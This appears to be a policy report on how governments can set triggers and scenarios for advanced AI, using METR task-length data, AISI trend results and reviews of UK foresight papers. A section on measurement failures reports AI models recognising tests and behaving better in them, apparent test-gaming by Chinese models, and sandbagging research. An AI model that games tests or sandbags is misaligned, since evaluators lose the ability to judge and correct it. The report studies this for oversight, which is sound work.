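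However, RAND's wording does not include a success rate. If Astra's success rate falls with task length as Claude Opus 4.6's did, it should complete about 40% of tasks that take a person two weeks. One official could reasonably say that AI has demonstrated the ability, and another could reply that METR's tasks are tidier than real projects. METR also times people who are new to the code, so it would rate a project that takes a company's own engineers three weeks as longer than that. A better trigger would specify the test, such as success in at least half of all attempts on ten projects that take experienced engineers 80 to 120 hours.

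The second trigger is harder to check because nobody publishes the share of AI research that AI has automated. The closest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises. A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace.

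A rough calculation converts the pace of research into the share that AI has automated. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research almost instantly and the rest takes as long as before. The work then takes (1 − *s*) of the old time, so it goes 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as fast. If research goes twice as fast, *s* is 50%, which is RAND's trigger. If AI accounts for only 80% of the gain, AI alone makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and *s* is 44%. The full range of estimates gives shares from 9% to 66%.

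The real share could also lie outside that range. AI might help with every task without fully automating any, or it might automate many tasks that weren't slowing the research down. So the evidence is not enough to tell whether AI has reached the second trigger, either at Anthropic or across the field. But both triggers only call for a review of the scenarios, which takes a few people a few weeks. AI is close enough to both that governments should start a review now.

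### A company's trigger in practice

Anthropic set a trigger of its own, and people already disagree about whether the company has reached it. Under its safety policy, overall AI progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

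*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's public and private accounts of AI's effect on its research differed. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

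A company at 1.97 could truthfully say that it had not reached a threshold of 2, even though the danger is the same. Governments can reduce this problem by setting an earlier level, perhaps 1.5, at which an outside body starts to investigate. They can also treat the threshold as reached when the responsible body cannot show that the true value is below it. This makes it harder to delay action by disputing measurements, but it also produces more false alarms.

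Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over a threshold can block action altogether, as they have in climate negotiations. Sarma and colleagues go further and advise against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached hundreds of millions of people, and policy did not change dramatically after either event. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. These are good reasons not to impose a licensing law automatically when AI reaches a certain test score. But an indicator is easy to ignore if nobody has to act on it. A sensible compromise is to require a named person to make and publish a decision by a deadline when a trigger is met, and to start a response automatically only if it is cheap and easy to reverse.

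### Who acts, and on what evidence

Mengesha and colleagues argue that, well before a threshold is reached, a state needs to know who will act and with what powers, money and expertise. It also has to decide what kind of evidence should trigger each response.

Demonstrated capability should trigger security measures. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if only its developer can use it. Officials therefore need access to models before release and staff who can test them. They should also ask what would stop someone from using a capability in practice, since a model that scores high on a hacking test does not always give attackers an advantage over defenders.

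Governments can wait for observed effects, such as rising claims or falling wages, before starting labour measures, as long as they have already built the systems for delivering help, which takes years. Sarma and colleagues point out that waiting for effects also assumes disruption will spread over years. If AI replaced many kinds of office work at once, workers might have no comparable jobs to retrain for. A labour policy therefore needs two triggers, an early one based on capability that starts the preparation and a later one based on effects that starts the payments.

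A register for the two ministries in the earlier examples might include these invented entries:

| Indicator | Trigger | Who must act | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's success at breaking into test copies of hospital software | 10% of attempts | Health ministry's head of security | Within 14 days, take the most exposed systems offline where hospitals can work without a connection |
| Open-weight models' lag on cyber tasks | Under 4 months | Health minister | Within 30 days, decide whether to speed up replacement |
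| AI's score on a test of office work | Matches trained clerks on half the tasks | Head of the benefits agency | Within 30 days, start recruiting claims staff |
| New benefit claims | Over 30,000 a week for four weeks | Employment minister | Within 7 days, decide whether to pay before checks |

### How early a trigger has to be

A trigger set at the level where AI becomes dangerous would come too late, because the response takes time. For an indicator that grows by doubling, the right level is:

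trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the danger level is a task length of 160 hours and the government needs 12 months to prepare its response. If task length doubles every four months, it will double three times during those 12 months, so the government must start when task length reaches 20 hours, one eighth of the danger level. If task length doubles every seven months, it will grow 3.3-fold in that time, and the government can wait until it reaches about 49 hours.

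| Lead time | Trigger, doubling every 7 months | Trigger, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours |
| 12 months | 49 hours | 20 hours |
| 24 months | 15 hours | 2.5 hours |

In September, AI was at about 40 hours, past the 20-hour trigger and approaching the 49-hour one. A government that started a 12-month response today would finish in December 2027. AI would reach 160 hours about one month before then on the slower path and about seven months before then on the faster path.

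AI passed both triggers for the 24-month response by early 2026. A government cannot wait for a warning before starting a response that slow, so it has to either decide from scenarios and forecasts or shorten the lead time. A ministry that cuts its lead time from 12 months to six, perhaps by signing contracts with suppliers in advance, can wait until the indicator reaches 57 hours instead of 20 on the fast path.

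The lead time should include the time officials take to notice and decide. METR published its figure for Astra about two months after the model came into use, and a committee that meets quarterly may not discuss it for another three months. Adding those five months to the original 12-month lead time lowers the trigger on the fast path from 20 hours to about 8.

A danger can begin later than the capability that causes it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a capability and criminals being able to use it. If developers guard a capable hacking model well and open-weight models take four months to catch up, the ministry can subtract four months from its lead time, which raises the trigger from 20 hours to 40. But the Institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so the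 true buffer may be much shorter.

The rule also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard for AI, but Fithian found this untrue between 2 and 30 minutes. On the fast path, a response that takes 36 months would need a trigger of 19 minutes, which falls in that range.

### The cost of a false alarm

An early trigger can make a government pay for protection before needing it. Suppose a ministry uses the 20-hour trigger and task length then doubles only every seven months. AI reaches 160-hour tasks 21 months later, so the response is ready nine months early. If the response costs £5 million a month to maintain, the ministry wastes £45 million.

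If the ministry uses the 49-hour trigger and task length doubles every four months, AI reaches 160-hour tasks in about seven months and the country is unprotected for about five months. At £30 million a month, the damage comes to about £154 million. The early trigger is therefore cheaper if the chance of the fast path is above 45 ÷ (45 + 154), or about 23%. If upkeep were £20 million a month, the chance would have to be above 54%.

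False alarms also make ministers less willing to respond. After two unnecessary emergency meetings, they may skip the third. The more indicators a team watches, the more false alarms it will get. If each of ten indicators has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 65%. Acting only when at least two indicators give a warning in the same year reduces the chance of a false alarm to 26%, but delays the response to a real danger that shows up in only one. This rule also helps much less if the indicators use the same tests, because they will then tend to be wrong together.

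The health ministry could limit the damage by staging its response. At the first trigger it could spend a few weeks testing current models on copies of its software, and commit to the full cost only if the models succeed. That would let it set the first trigger low enough to allow for measurement errors. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise METR's task lengths by 28% to 47%, so a model measured at 16 hours might already have passed 20.

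### What AISI tracks for the British government

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023, many of them under agreements with the companies. It published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, covering models released up to that October. The main trends were steep:

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at cyber tasks for people new to the profession | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% |
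| Success at software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Answers to open-ended biology questions | Worse than people with PhDs in 2022 | Up to 60% better |
| Success at simplified steps towards copying itself | Under 5% in early 2023 | About 60% |
| Expert time needed to defeat a leading model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

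AI also completed its first cyber tasks at the level of a professional with ten years' experience. Open models trailed the best private ones by four to eight months. AISI found almost no relationship between a system's capability and how well its safeguards resisted attack, so governments cannot assume that safety will improve with capability.

The results come from tests of the models, but AISI does not name the models or companies, so readers cannot tell whose safeguards are weak. AISI warns that the results are not a forecast and may understate what AI can do, because its testers often had limited access and did not always give models the best tools. Models succeeded much less often at the later steps of copying themselves, such as keeping control of rented computers.

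The AI Security Institute (AISI) intended to publish regular editions, but no second one appears to have come out by early December 2026. It has instead published shorter updates on single subjects. One of them, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, shows how quickly a trigger can go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months. For the 12-month response and a danger level of 160 hours, the change would lower the trigger from 57 hours to 27. Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend.

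A later version of Mythos Preview also completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had finished before. AISI had already tested an earlier version, so triggers should apply to updates as well as new releases.

### How measurements fail

Tests become less useful as models improve. GPT-3 scored about 43% on the MMLU knowledge test in 2020. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86%, close to human experts, and the test could no longer distinguish between the leading models. AISI's cyber tests are reaching the same point. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks of eight hours or more.

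The remedy is to keep adding harder tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. That narrowed the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.5 considerably. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31, because paying experts for days of work on each task is expensive. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A ministry with a 20-hour trigger could not have reliably told whether a model had reached it until METR added longer tasks in November. Officials should therefore check that a test goes well beyond the trigger level, and order a replacement before models reach the top of the test's range.

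Test questions also get into models' training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions before. Testers can keep their questions secret, write new ones every month or have a computer generate them during the test. But outsiders find it harder to check whether a secret test is fair, and if new questions are easier than old ones, scores can rise even if models haven't improved. Testers also have to send their questions to a company's computers to run a model, so METR requires providers of open models to keep no record of its private tasks.

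Officials may not see the most capable models, because developers use them internally before release. Companies can give testers early access but limit what the testers publish. When METR worked at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the hidden material. A law could give a government body the right to see unreleased models and internal figures on research automation. That body would need secure offices and staff who could understand the evidence, and the public would have to trust its judgement. It would have no power over developers in other countries.

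More AI models now identify situations as likely tests, and they may behave better in them than in real use. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American ones.

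Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and watch how models behave in ordinary work. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. But realistic tests are expensive to build, and monitoring real use may reveal a problem only after it has done harm.

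A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests and found no unprompted reasoning about sandbagging, although a few models detected that they were being tested and acted differently. AISI has also tried programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models but less well on a larger one doing a complex task, partly because deliberate failure can look like an honest mistake.

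Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging makes it look less capable. If a model breaks into a fresh copy of the hospital software, it has the ability, even if it suspected it was being tested. If it fails, the ministry has learned less and should not cancel a response on that evidence alone.

### When to look again

An indicator's doubling time is a guide to how often officials should check it. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 1.8-fold between quarterly readings and tenfold between yearly ones. To keep growth between readings below 1.5-fold, officials have to check about every two months. Unemployment changes more slowly, so the usual monthly or quarterly statistics are enough.

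Scenarios take longer to revise than a row of numbers, and departments need time to use them. A workable routine would be to update the fast indicators every two months, recalculate the triggers each quarter and rewrite the scenarios once a year. Mengesha and colleagues recommend repeating the whole exercise whenever an indicator crosses an agreed level, even if no update is due. For the hospitals, a sudden fall in the open-weight gap should prompt a review that week.

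Frequent revision also gives officials a chance to avoid acting. A ministry that has no money for a response may raise the trigger just before AI reaches it, and can usually find a technical reason for doing so. It should be free to lower a trigger at any time, but should have to publish its reasons and get an outside reviewer's agreement before raising one. The plan should have an expiry date, after which the minister must either renew it or explain to parliament why nobody has reviewed it.

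## Whether past scenarios held up and whether governments acted on them

A government that regularly revises its scenarios can compare the old ones with events before it writes new ones. GO-Science's first set, which officials wrote in autumn 2023 about the world of 2030, is old enough for this because more than three of the seven years have passed.

### The 2023 scenarios three years on

The table lists the main statements about capability in the Government Office for Science's five 2023 scenarios. The scenarios contradict one another, so they could never all come true, and a statement that is still false in 2026 may be true by 2030. But readers can already check whether AI has stayed within the range of scenarios given to officials.

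| Statement about AI by 2030 | Scenario | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models handle more kinds of data, write longer documents and analyse data | All five | Reached |
| Agents plan long tasks, set their own sub-goals and learn to use new software | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Reached, though by large companies and not first by open-source developers |
| A system can work on one task for days or weeks | Knife's Edge | Reached in software, where the best models complete about half of the tasks that take a person a week |
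| Evaluators cannot tell whether a system behaves well only because it recognises a test | Knife's Edge | Reached |
| A system can complete almost any task without special training | Knife's Edge | Not reached |
| Robots and driverless vehicles cause widespread disruption to jobs | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Not reached |
| A system "might be capable" of rapid self-improvement | Knife's Edge | Too vague to judge |
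| People can hardly tell AI content from human work | AI "Wild West" | Too vague, because it depends on who is checking and how |
| AI still struggles with complex reasoning and usually needs close supervision | AI Disappoints | Overtaken |

The last row matters most. In the AI Disappoints scenario, only organisations that had overcome practical barriers were using even semi-autonomous agents in 2030. AI passed that level years before 2030, so the bottom of the range was much too low. A department that used this scenario as its cautious case in 2024 was planning for a future that had almost no chance of happening.

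GO-Science has in effect accepted this. It replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn because AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". It also gave a capability score of 1 to Open Frontier, the successor to the "Wild West" scenario, which had scored 3. Progress that had looked moderate in 2023 was by 2026 close to the slowest that officials considered plausible.

The top of the range has held up better. The Government Office for Science's companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), described autonomous agents that frequently got stuck in a loop. It named six abilities that more general systems would need: better memory, planning, accuracy, autonomy, understanding of the physical world, and some capacity to improve after release. Developers have since made great progress on planning and autonomy, but much less on improvement after release. In June 2026 the office wrote that AI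 systems still had no natural way to keep learning from experience.

The companion paper also listed "more complex mathematics" among the improvements that experts expected. None of the five scenario narratives included this, although mathematics became one of the fields where AI advanced most. Other statements in the paper were too broad to be wrong. For example, the experts GO-Science consulted gave dates for the first AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive.

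The easiest statements to check are the "key turning points in 2025" that GO-Science wrote for each scenario. Six of them had fairly clear outcomes:

| Turning point | What happened |
|---|---|
| Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips | No |
| Open-source researchers succeed with less computing power | Broadly yes, though the main example came from a company, China's DeepSeek |
| AI from authoritarian states sells worldwide at competitive prices | Yes |
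| A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems | No, the leading developers kept building general ones |
| A breakthrough calms fears that larger models will stop improving | Broadly yes, but it was a new way of training models to reason and not a new design |
| Investors pull out of AI and cause a brief financial crisis | No, the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 |

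Three hits out of six is not impressive by itself, because a set of scenarios that includes both a boom and a crash will always be right about one of them. The two hits on cheap and Chinese models are more useful, because many people in 2023 assumed that a few American companies would keep a long lead. A department that took the "Wild West" scenario seriously would have asked early whether its staff could use a Chinese model.

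The public got little benefit from this. GO-Science published the scenarios on 28 April 2025, when a third of the year was over and DeepSeek's low-cost model had been out for three months. Officials could read them earlier, but outside experts could not point out errors until the dates given for several events had passed.

### The June 2026 scenarios after six months

Six months is a short time in which to judge scenarios for 2030, but some of the slower ones are already under strain. This table uses the three capability paths in the set that GO-Science published in June 2026:

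| Statement about AI in 2030 | Path | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Completes software tasks that take a person days | Slows | Reached at a 50% success rate |
| Writes nearly all code | Slows | Too vague, because nobody counts all the code in the world |
| Remains limited at producing novel insights | Slows | Contradicted on one reading |
| Remains poor at retaining skills learnt after release | Slows | Still true |
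| Completes projects that take a person a month or longer | Continues | Not reached |
| Automates most of what a remote worker does | Continues | Not reached |
| Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Takes off | Not reached |
| Compresses decades of scientific breakthroughs into years | Takes off | Too vague, because there is no agreed way to count them |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both describe AI in 2030 as still "limited at producing novel insights". Results in mathematics have put this in dispute. Five months after GO-Science published the scenarios, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859. It was the most famous of several major open problems that AI helped to solve that autumn.

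The wording can still be right if read narrowly, because "limited" does not mean unable. In the same two scenarios, AI outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, and GO-Science's glossary counts parts of mathematics among these. A computer cannot check a new idea for a medical trial or a pensions policy in the same way. In tests this autumn, experts found AI-designed evaluations useless and rejected AI-written papers on open-ended research questions. A reader can therefore accept the proofs and still expect AI to have few original ideas in other fields in 2030.

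The more natural reading of "novel insight" includes new ideas in mathematics. On that reading, the slower scenarios are already wrong about 2030, because AI can already produce such ideas and will not lose the ability. GO-Science's own examples support this reading. Its middle path includes mathematics among the fields in which AI outperforms experts, while its slow path lists optimisation instead. So in mathematics at least, AI is ahead of the slow path. The next edition could avoid the ambiguity by making separate statements about new results that a computer can check and about ideas whose value people have to judge.

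The slow path's forecast for task length has a similar problem. On that path, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that take an experienced person days, and progress slows only after 2028. But METR's measure of task length had already reached about 40 hours in September 2026. If it doubled every seven months, the slower of the two rates used earlier, it would reach about 580 hours, or more than three working months, by December 2028.

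The answer changes if AI has to be reliable. The tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 80% of the time were about a tenth as long as those it could complete 50% of the time. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, its task length at 80% is now about four hours and would grow to about 58 hours by the end of 2028, which is still a matter of days. Slow Burn therefore remains plausible as an account of work that an employer could rely on AI to do, but not of what AI can sometimes do. The employment ministry from the earlier examples could keep using the scenario, but the health ministry should not, because a hacker needs to succeed only once.

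The slower scenarios also fit well with AI use in the workplace. A quarter of UK firms use AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it. If all firms were the same size, fewer than one employee in 12 would be using AI at work. The true figure is probably higher because large firms adopt AI more often, but it is still far from the widespread automation of the Transformation Economy scenario.

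Evidence on jobs points the same way. GO-Science found that hiring had slowed more for junior posts and for work that AI can do, but found little solid evidence that AI was the cause. Slow Burn describes a similar pattern, in which employers mainly replace junior staff or hire fewer of them. Robots also remain close to the slow path, where they do repetitive work in factories and other controlled places. GO-Science expects conventional robots to stay more common than humanoid ones in the near term, because hardware and training data still limit the humanoid ones.

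By late 2026, AI capabilities were advancing at least as fast as on the middle path, while AI's economic effects were close to those in Slow Burn. None of the five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption, and after six months that looks like the most important gap in the set.

### Does scenario planning improve judgement?

Scenarios can be useful even if none of them comes true, as long as they help people make better decisions. The usual example is the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s its planners wrote a set of scenarios, including one in which oil-producing states restricted supply. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption of that kind. But this is one case, and people remember it because it went well, while companies that made worse decisions because of their scenarios had less reason to write about them.

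*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether scenario planning corrects two common biases: tunnel vision, which draws attention to the most familiar future, and anchoring, which keeps people close to their first assumption. *Types of scenario planning and their effectiveness* (Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette, 2023) brings together earlier reviews of the field. Comparing them was difficult because researchers use the same name for quite different procedures, so a good result for one is weak evidence that another works.

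A few researchers have run experiments on scenario planning. *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) describes two field studies in which practising experts judged long-term investments before and after considering them in several scenarios. On average, the experts' confidence in their judgements did not change. They came to favour an investment more if it did well in a scenario and less if it did badly. After using several scenarios, they preferred more flexible investments.

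This is encouraging for a ministry that has to choose between replacing all its software at once and doing it in stages. But if the experts' opinion of an investment depends on the scenario they are shown, whoever picks the scenarios can influence the decision. The health department could have influenced its staff in this way by choosing three futures with highly capable AI. A preference for flexibility is also not always wise, because a flexible option usually costs more or takes longer.

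Meissner and Wulf (2013) found in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* that management students who went through a full scenario process were less prone to the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain or as a loss. The benefit may be smaller in a government, where officials have to defend budgets and satisfy ministers, unlike students working on a case.

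The political scientist Philip Tetlock also found that imagining scenarios can harm forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists how likely various futures were for countries such as Canada, then had them imagine in detail how each could come about. This raised their probability estimates, and those for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more affected than the stubborn ones because they could see how almost anything might happen.

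These results are compatible, because imagining several futures seems to make people less attached to one plan but worse at judging how likely each future is. As with exercises, a ministry should therefore collect probabilities first and check that they add up to 100%.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried to measure whether a set of scenarios tends to include what later happens. They used a computer program that generates scenarios from a description of a subject. They gave it six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. In the resulting scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Those five included all three pairs that had actually gone to war by January 2026.

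Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three. However, the researchers wrote the program after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced which countries and rules they chose. In a second test, on shipping, the program found both the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. A fairer test would freeze the rules today and count the hits in 2031, but nobody has such a result for AI scenarios.

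### From a workshop to a decision

It is much easier to show that officials used a scenario than that it changed what they did. GO-Science reports that departments have used its scenarios widely and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This is the office's account of its own work, and neither edition names a law, budget or programme that changed as a result.

The 2023 papers are the most promising place to look for signs that a government acted on its scenarios, because GO-Science prepared them for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. In a speech on 26 October, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, presented the government's papers on AI risk and announced that the UK would set up what is now AISI. A week later, 28 countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on managing the risks of advanced AI.

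The papers probably deserve little credit for AISI. In April 2023, the month GO-Science began its research, the government had already announced £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI. Ministers may have found the papers useful for explaining a decision they had largely made.

The declaration is also weaker evidence than it appears. Its definition of "frontier AI" closely resembles the one in the Government Office for Science's paper, probably because both definitions came from the same source rather than because diplomats copied the paper. GO-Science said that it was using the government's chosen definition. The papers gave delegates a common account of the risks, which may have made agreement easier, but nothing on the public record shows what any country would have done without them.

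The health department's adaptation of three scenarios is the best-documented case of a UK department using them. GO-Science describes the process in detail but reports no resulting decision, such as rewriting a strategy or moving a hospital programme forward.

The work may still have had an effect. Advice to UK ministers is usually confidential, and an official who dropped a weak plan after a workshop would have little reason to announce it. As a result, taxpayers cannot tell whether the scenarios are worth their cost, and GO-Science cannot easily learn which parts of them helped.

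The Netherlands offers a clearer case from another field. In 2008 a government committee published *Working Together with Water*, a report on how the country could cope if the sea rose by as much as 1.3 metres by 2100. The committee recommended a new law, a dedicated fund and a commissioner to lead the work. Parliament passed the Delta Act, which took effect in 2012 and created the fund and the post. The commissioner now proposes a programme of work every year. Mengesha and colleagues cite Dutch flood protection as an example of planners monitoring conditions and adapting their plans, and would like governments to do the same for AI.

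| Foresight | What the public record shows | Did it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| GO-Science papers, UK, 2023 | Background for the summit and the prime minister's speech | Possibly, but the money for AISI came first |
| Health department's scenarios, UK | Interviews and improved scenarios | None recorded |
| Delta Committee, Netherlands, 2008 | A law, a fund and a commissioner that match its recommendations | Yes |

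The Dutch had advantages that AI planners lack. A flood in 1953 had killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, so nobody had to be persuaded that the danger was real, and the sea rises slowly enough for a law to take four years. But the committee also told parliament what to do and who should be responsible for it, which GO-Science deliberately avoids. Scenarios without recommendations are easier for every department to accept, but they are also easier to ignore.

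The US Congress has instead ordered the Pentagon's committee on future AI to write a policy as well as an analysis. If the committee delivers its report in January, outsiders will be able to check whether later budgets follow it.

### Why governments ignore good foresight

The UK's pandemic planning shows that a government can prepare for a danger for years and still be unready. Officials ranked influenza as the country's top risk, wrote a national strategy in 2011, and rehearsed it.

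In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The 2011 strategy covered only influenza. It focused on coping with the effects of a disease that was already spreading, with too little attention to stopping the spread. As a result, the UK had no adequate plan for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine.

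In February 2016, health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. The participants discussed quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment, all of which mattered greatly in the COVID-19 pandemic four years later, but the government did not rewrite its pandemic strategy after the exercise.

That October a much larger exercise, Cygnus, tested the response to an influenza pandemic and produced 22 lessons. By June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, officials had finished acting on only eight of them, partly because the government had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Moving them was a reasonable response to an urgent deadline, but nobody made sure that the pandemic planning restarted.

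The Inquiry also found that too many bodies shared responsibility for emergencies, in a structure so complicated that it was hard to see who was in charge. Ministers did not hear a wide enough range of scientific opinion and did too little to challenge the advice they received. Hallett recommended a single cabinet-level committee for emergencies, an independent body to check the country's preparations, and a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. She also recommended that the government publish the lessons of any major exercise within three months and a plan to act on them within six.

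These findings show that the planners considered too few futures and that the government failed to act on lessons it already had. Better scenarios could have corrected only the first failure. A country could repeat both mistakes with AI if it prepared only for cyberattacks by criminals, discovered in an exercise that it had no power to shut down an escaped model, and then assigned nobody to fix the problem.

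Ministers also leave before the work produces results. Three people served as UK technology secretary between the November 2023 summit and autumn 2025, and the country has had at least three prime ministers since GO-Science started its first set of scenarios. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026) is addressed to Andy Burnham's government, which inherited scenarios it did not commission. A new minister has more to gain from starting something new than from completing a predecessor's planned fixes.

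Budget timing is another obstacle. In June 2025 the UK government fixed departments' day-to-day spending until March 2029. GO-Science published its new scenarios a year later, so a department that found an expensive weakness in its plans would have had to take the money to fix it from something else. The government had planned its next spending review for 2027. Equally good foresight has a much better chance of being acted on if it is ready a few months before a review rather than a few months after.

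The people who produce the foresight are partly to blame. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts seldom show what difference a decision would make. A minister told of a 20% chance of a serious AI-enabled attack does not learn whether spending £100 million would reduce it to 5% or to 19%. The RAND team adds that plans based on forecasts usually get made only when somebody senior insists on them.

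The simplest remedy would be to extend Hallett's rule for exercises to cover scenarios. Each department that uses a set of scenarios would have six months to publish what it changed, what it decided not to change and who is responsible for the rest. Departments could keep sensitive details private. They might hold fewer workshops as a result, but workshops that nobody is willing to report on probably wouldn't have changed anything.

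### When a forecast speeds up what it describes

Some forecasts have the opposite problem, because people act on them and so make them come true sooner. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity and compare AI forecasting with Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. No law of nature required this pace, but chip makers and their suppliers began to use the prediction as a timetable, since any company that fell behind expected its rivals to stay on schedule. The industry eventually wrote shared roadmaps to keep to the timetable.

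Forecasts about AI can work in a similar way by attracting investment. GO-Science pointed out in 2023 that AI companies need investors to believe their models will become powerful. If investors hear that larger models will be far more capable, they pay for more chips, and the extra computing power helps produce those models. A trend such as METR's task length therefore partly reflects what people expected, and it could break suddenly if they stopped believing in it.

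Rivalry between countries is more dangerous. Suppose that two countries are each deciding whether to rush the development of advanced AI and neglect safety. These invented numbers show the harm to one of them:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | 0 | 10 |
| **This country rushes** | 2 | 6 |

Both countries are best off if neither rushes. If *p* is the probability that the rival rushes, the expected harm is 10*p* from holding back and 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 4*p*, from rushing. Rushing is therefore less harmful when *p* is above one third. A government that thinks the chance is 25% will hold back, but if an alarming report raises its estimate to 40%, it will rush, even if the rival had no intention of doing so. The rival may then see this and rush too.

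In the late 1950s, American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. Fear of this "missile gap" helped justify a large American build-up. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles.

There are signs of the same reasoning about AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. In May 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read a paper by an earlier guest of Douthat's, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* warns that a race could end in disaster. But when Douthat asked about a pause, Vance worried that China would not pause too, and that Americans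 could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

Neither example proves that a forecast accelerated anything. The commission only made a recommendation, and Vance already favoured rapid development of AI. American and Chinese companies also had strong commercial reasons to compete. Still, scenario writers cannot control which parts of their work politicians remember.

Keeping alarming forecasts secret would be a poor solution because outsiders could not correct them, and an exaggerated estimate does more damage when nobody can challenge it. Belief in the missile gap lasted partly because the best evidence against it was classified. Warnings can also lead people to prevent the harm described, as when a company strengthens its safeguards before releasing a dangerous model.

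Forecasters can reduce the risk by separating what AI will be able to do from what a rival intends to do. Testing institutes can assess AI's capabilities, but judging a rival's intentions requires separate evidence, such as chip purchases or data centre construction. In the example above, only evidence about the rival's intentions should change *p*. A government that publishes a scenario like Take-Off could also publish one in which the same capability arrives but the rivals agree on limits, so that readers do not assume a race will follow.
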